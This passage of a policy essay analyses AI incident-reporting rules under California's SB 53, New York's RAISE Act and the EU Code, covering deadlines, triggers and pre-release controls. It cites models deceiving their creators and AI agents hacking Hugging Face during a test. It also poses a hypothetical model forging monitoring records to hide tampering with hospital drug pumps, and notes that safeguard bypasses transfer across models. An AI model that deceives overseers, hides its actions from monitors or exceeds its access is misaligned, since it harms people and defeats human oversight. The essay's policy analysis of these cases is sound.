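Under the state's November 2026 proposals, developers would remain primarily responsible for containment, but the state would no longer rely on their word. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut their models down in an emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies choose their own.

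### When a late report can prevent the next incident

A report that comes too late for one incident may still help to prevent another. How much it can help depends on how the harm is divided between them. Suppose a fault would cause ten equally bad incidents, a month apart. If the developer reports the first on day 15 and the warning leads to a fix before the second, the report prevents 90% of the harm, although it does nothing for the first victims. Now suppose the first incident accounts for 99% of all the harm the fault would ever cause. The same report, followed by the same fix, prevents 1%. (Both cases are invented.)

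The warning can also help other companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different developers often share weaknesses, so a method of getting past one model's safeguards may work on many others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to other developers as well as to governments, so that each can decide how to respond. SB 53 creates no channel for sharing between developers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its own logs.

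The defence fails when the first incident is itself the catastrophe. A report on day 15 that a model helped someone release a deadly pathogen might prevent a second attack, but it would do little good if the first had already killed most of the people at risk. SB 53's provision on catastrophic risk has this weakness. On its natural reading, it requires a report only after an event has done catastrophic harm, and it doesn't require earlier reports of smaller events.

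A late report gives useful warning only if small failures come before large ones and developers report the small ones. There is some reason to expect small failures to come first. OpenAI's staff noticed misbehaving agents three times before the July attack. The California Report also discusses experiments in which models deceived their creators. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes the report's assessment that this behaviour, though "currently benign", may "possibly foreshadow future harm". But SB 53 requires developers to report harmless misbehaviour only if it meets the demanding test for deception. Anyone who defends the deadlines because reports give warning therefore has a reason to want earlier triggers for reporting.

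### What faster reports would cost

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, calls the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 "aggressive". The EU's NIS2 directive allows only 24 hours for an early warning. Still, faster reports may contain less information, be mistaken, or expose details that an attacker could use.

The loss of detail would be small in California, because SB 53 requires so little. A developer that has discovered a critical safety incident must already know roughly what happened and why it qualifies, and it can quickly find out whether the model was in internal use. It could email all of this the same day. The loss would be greater under the Code, which requires a much fuller initial report, but signatories may leave gaps in it.

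False alarms are a more serious problem. A shorter deadline gives the developer less time to rule out a mistake, though it doesn't make more events reportable. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a burden. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer therefore can't meet a short deadline just by forwarding its alerts to the state, because many would be false and they would miss some real incidents.

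This problem should be worse under the Code than under SB 53, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm starts the clock under the Code, while SB 53 requires discovery. The working group's warning about noise concerns which events to report, so it is a stronger argument against wider triggers than against shorter deadlines.

Early reports are more likely than late ones to describe unfixed flaws. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports about the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. It sets no equivalent limit for police who receive a 24-hour alert, although these alerts are the most likely to describe an ongoing danger. Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosing specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them before telling anyone else. Developers could follow that advice and still report quickly by leaving the technical details out of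 the first notice and sending them separately to the people who need them.

### The two-day deadline for irreversible disruption

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the deadlines in SB 53 and the Code as tiered by severity, but the fastest deadline in each does not fit that description neatly.

The Code's two-day deadline applies only to a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and *irreversible*. A critic could fairly call this backwards because, taken literally, it gives officials the earliest notice of damage that nobody can undo, while a serious outage that engineers might still reverse doesn't trigger the deadline.

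A better reading is that damage can be irreversible for those already affected and still be spreading to others. If an agent destroys the control software at one water plant, officials may have time to protect other plants that use the same software, and they also have to get water to the people who have lost it. The word "irreversible" may also be meant to exclude ordinary outages. The Code takes the word from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which Article 73 refers to when it sets its own two-day deadline.

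These readings explain the short deadline, but they don't justify limiting it to irreversible disruptions. Two days into an outage, a signatory often won't know whether the damage is permanent. A cautious one would report anyway, but one that expected to restore the service could reasonably wait, and might miss the period when outside help would have been most useful. It would be better to require the first report for any serious disruption and address permanence in a later one.

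### The 24-hour rule's entry condition

California's 24-hour rule is the only deadline in either regime that depends on future harm. But it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already occurred. A developer that sees an imminent danger to life before anyone has been hurt will therefore usually have no duty to report it.

Deception by a model is probably the only route by which SB 53 can require an urgent alert before the first injury. Suppose a model forges its developer's monitoring records to hide that it is tampering with a hospital's drug pumps, and an engineer notices before any patient receives a wrong dose. If the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the event is already a critical safety incident, and the danger to patients triggers the 24-hour rule. The route is narrow, because a model that tampered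 with the same pumps openly wouldn't qualify.

On the most charitable reading, the rule is meant for incidents that are getting worse. Once one person has been hurt, officials have less reason to doubt the danger, and an alert can protect others. This reasoning fits an outbreak or a faulty software update. Legislators may also have assumed that any company that saw a threat to life would call the police without being required to, but that assumption would make the rule unnecessary after an injury too.

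Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident to exclude thefts of model weights that had hurt nobody. This also narrowed the 24-hour rule, and the bill's history suggests that they may not have intended that effect.

### Shorter deadlines, earlier triggers or control before release

A critic who accepts some version of the argument could ask for shorter deadlines, earlier triggers or more control before release. California's November proposals include all three, but the case for each depends on a different part of the argument.

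**Shorter deadlines** follow from the part of premise 3 about deadlines that allow days. They help contain harm only if it is still growing when the report arrives, so the critic can't also claim that the worst harms are over in minutes. In that case, a report after 48 hours would be as useless for containment as one after 15 days. A shorter deadline also does little by itself. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours but uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face probably wouldn't be reportable there either.

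The case for earlier triggers depends on the other part of premise 3, that most events become reportable only after harm. It also assumes that dangerous incidents give some warning that a developer can detect. According to CalMatters, Newsom's executive order of September 2026 asked for recommendations on extending reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Earlier triggers make sense even if reports exist for learning, since a near miss is evidence too. They are also compatible with the working group's advice to start narrow, because the group expected the criteria to change with the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues point out that California has widened its data breach law several times in response to new threats. The break-ins of 2026 are a good reason to widen SB 53 as well.

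The case for **more control before release** depends on premise 2 and on the missing premise about speed. If a harm would be complete before anyone could respond, no deadline or trigger can contain it, and it can only be prevented. The facts behind this case are the least certain. The working group acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe and irreversible harms are, and supporters of SB 53's narrow approach, such as the Reason Foundation, would object to basing rules on harms that nobody has yet seen. But the critic only has to show that a few of the worst AI harms could be that fast, and that checks before release would have a reasonable chance of preventing them.

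Release may also be the wrong point to impose control. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so a rule requiring approval before release wouldn't have applied to it. The November proposals would instead require independent testing from training onwards. As Random Lengths News reports, they would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so a law requiring more testing would also have to require secure places to do it.
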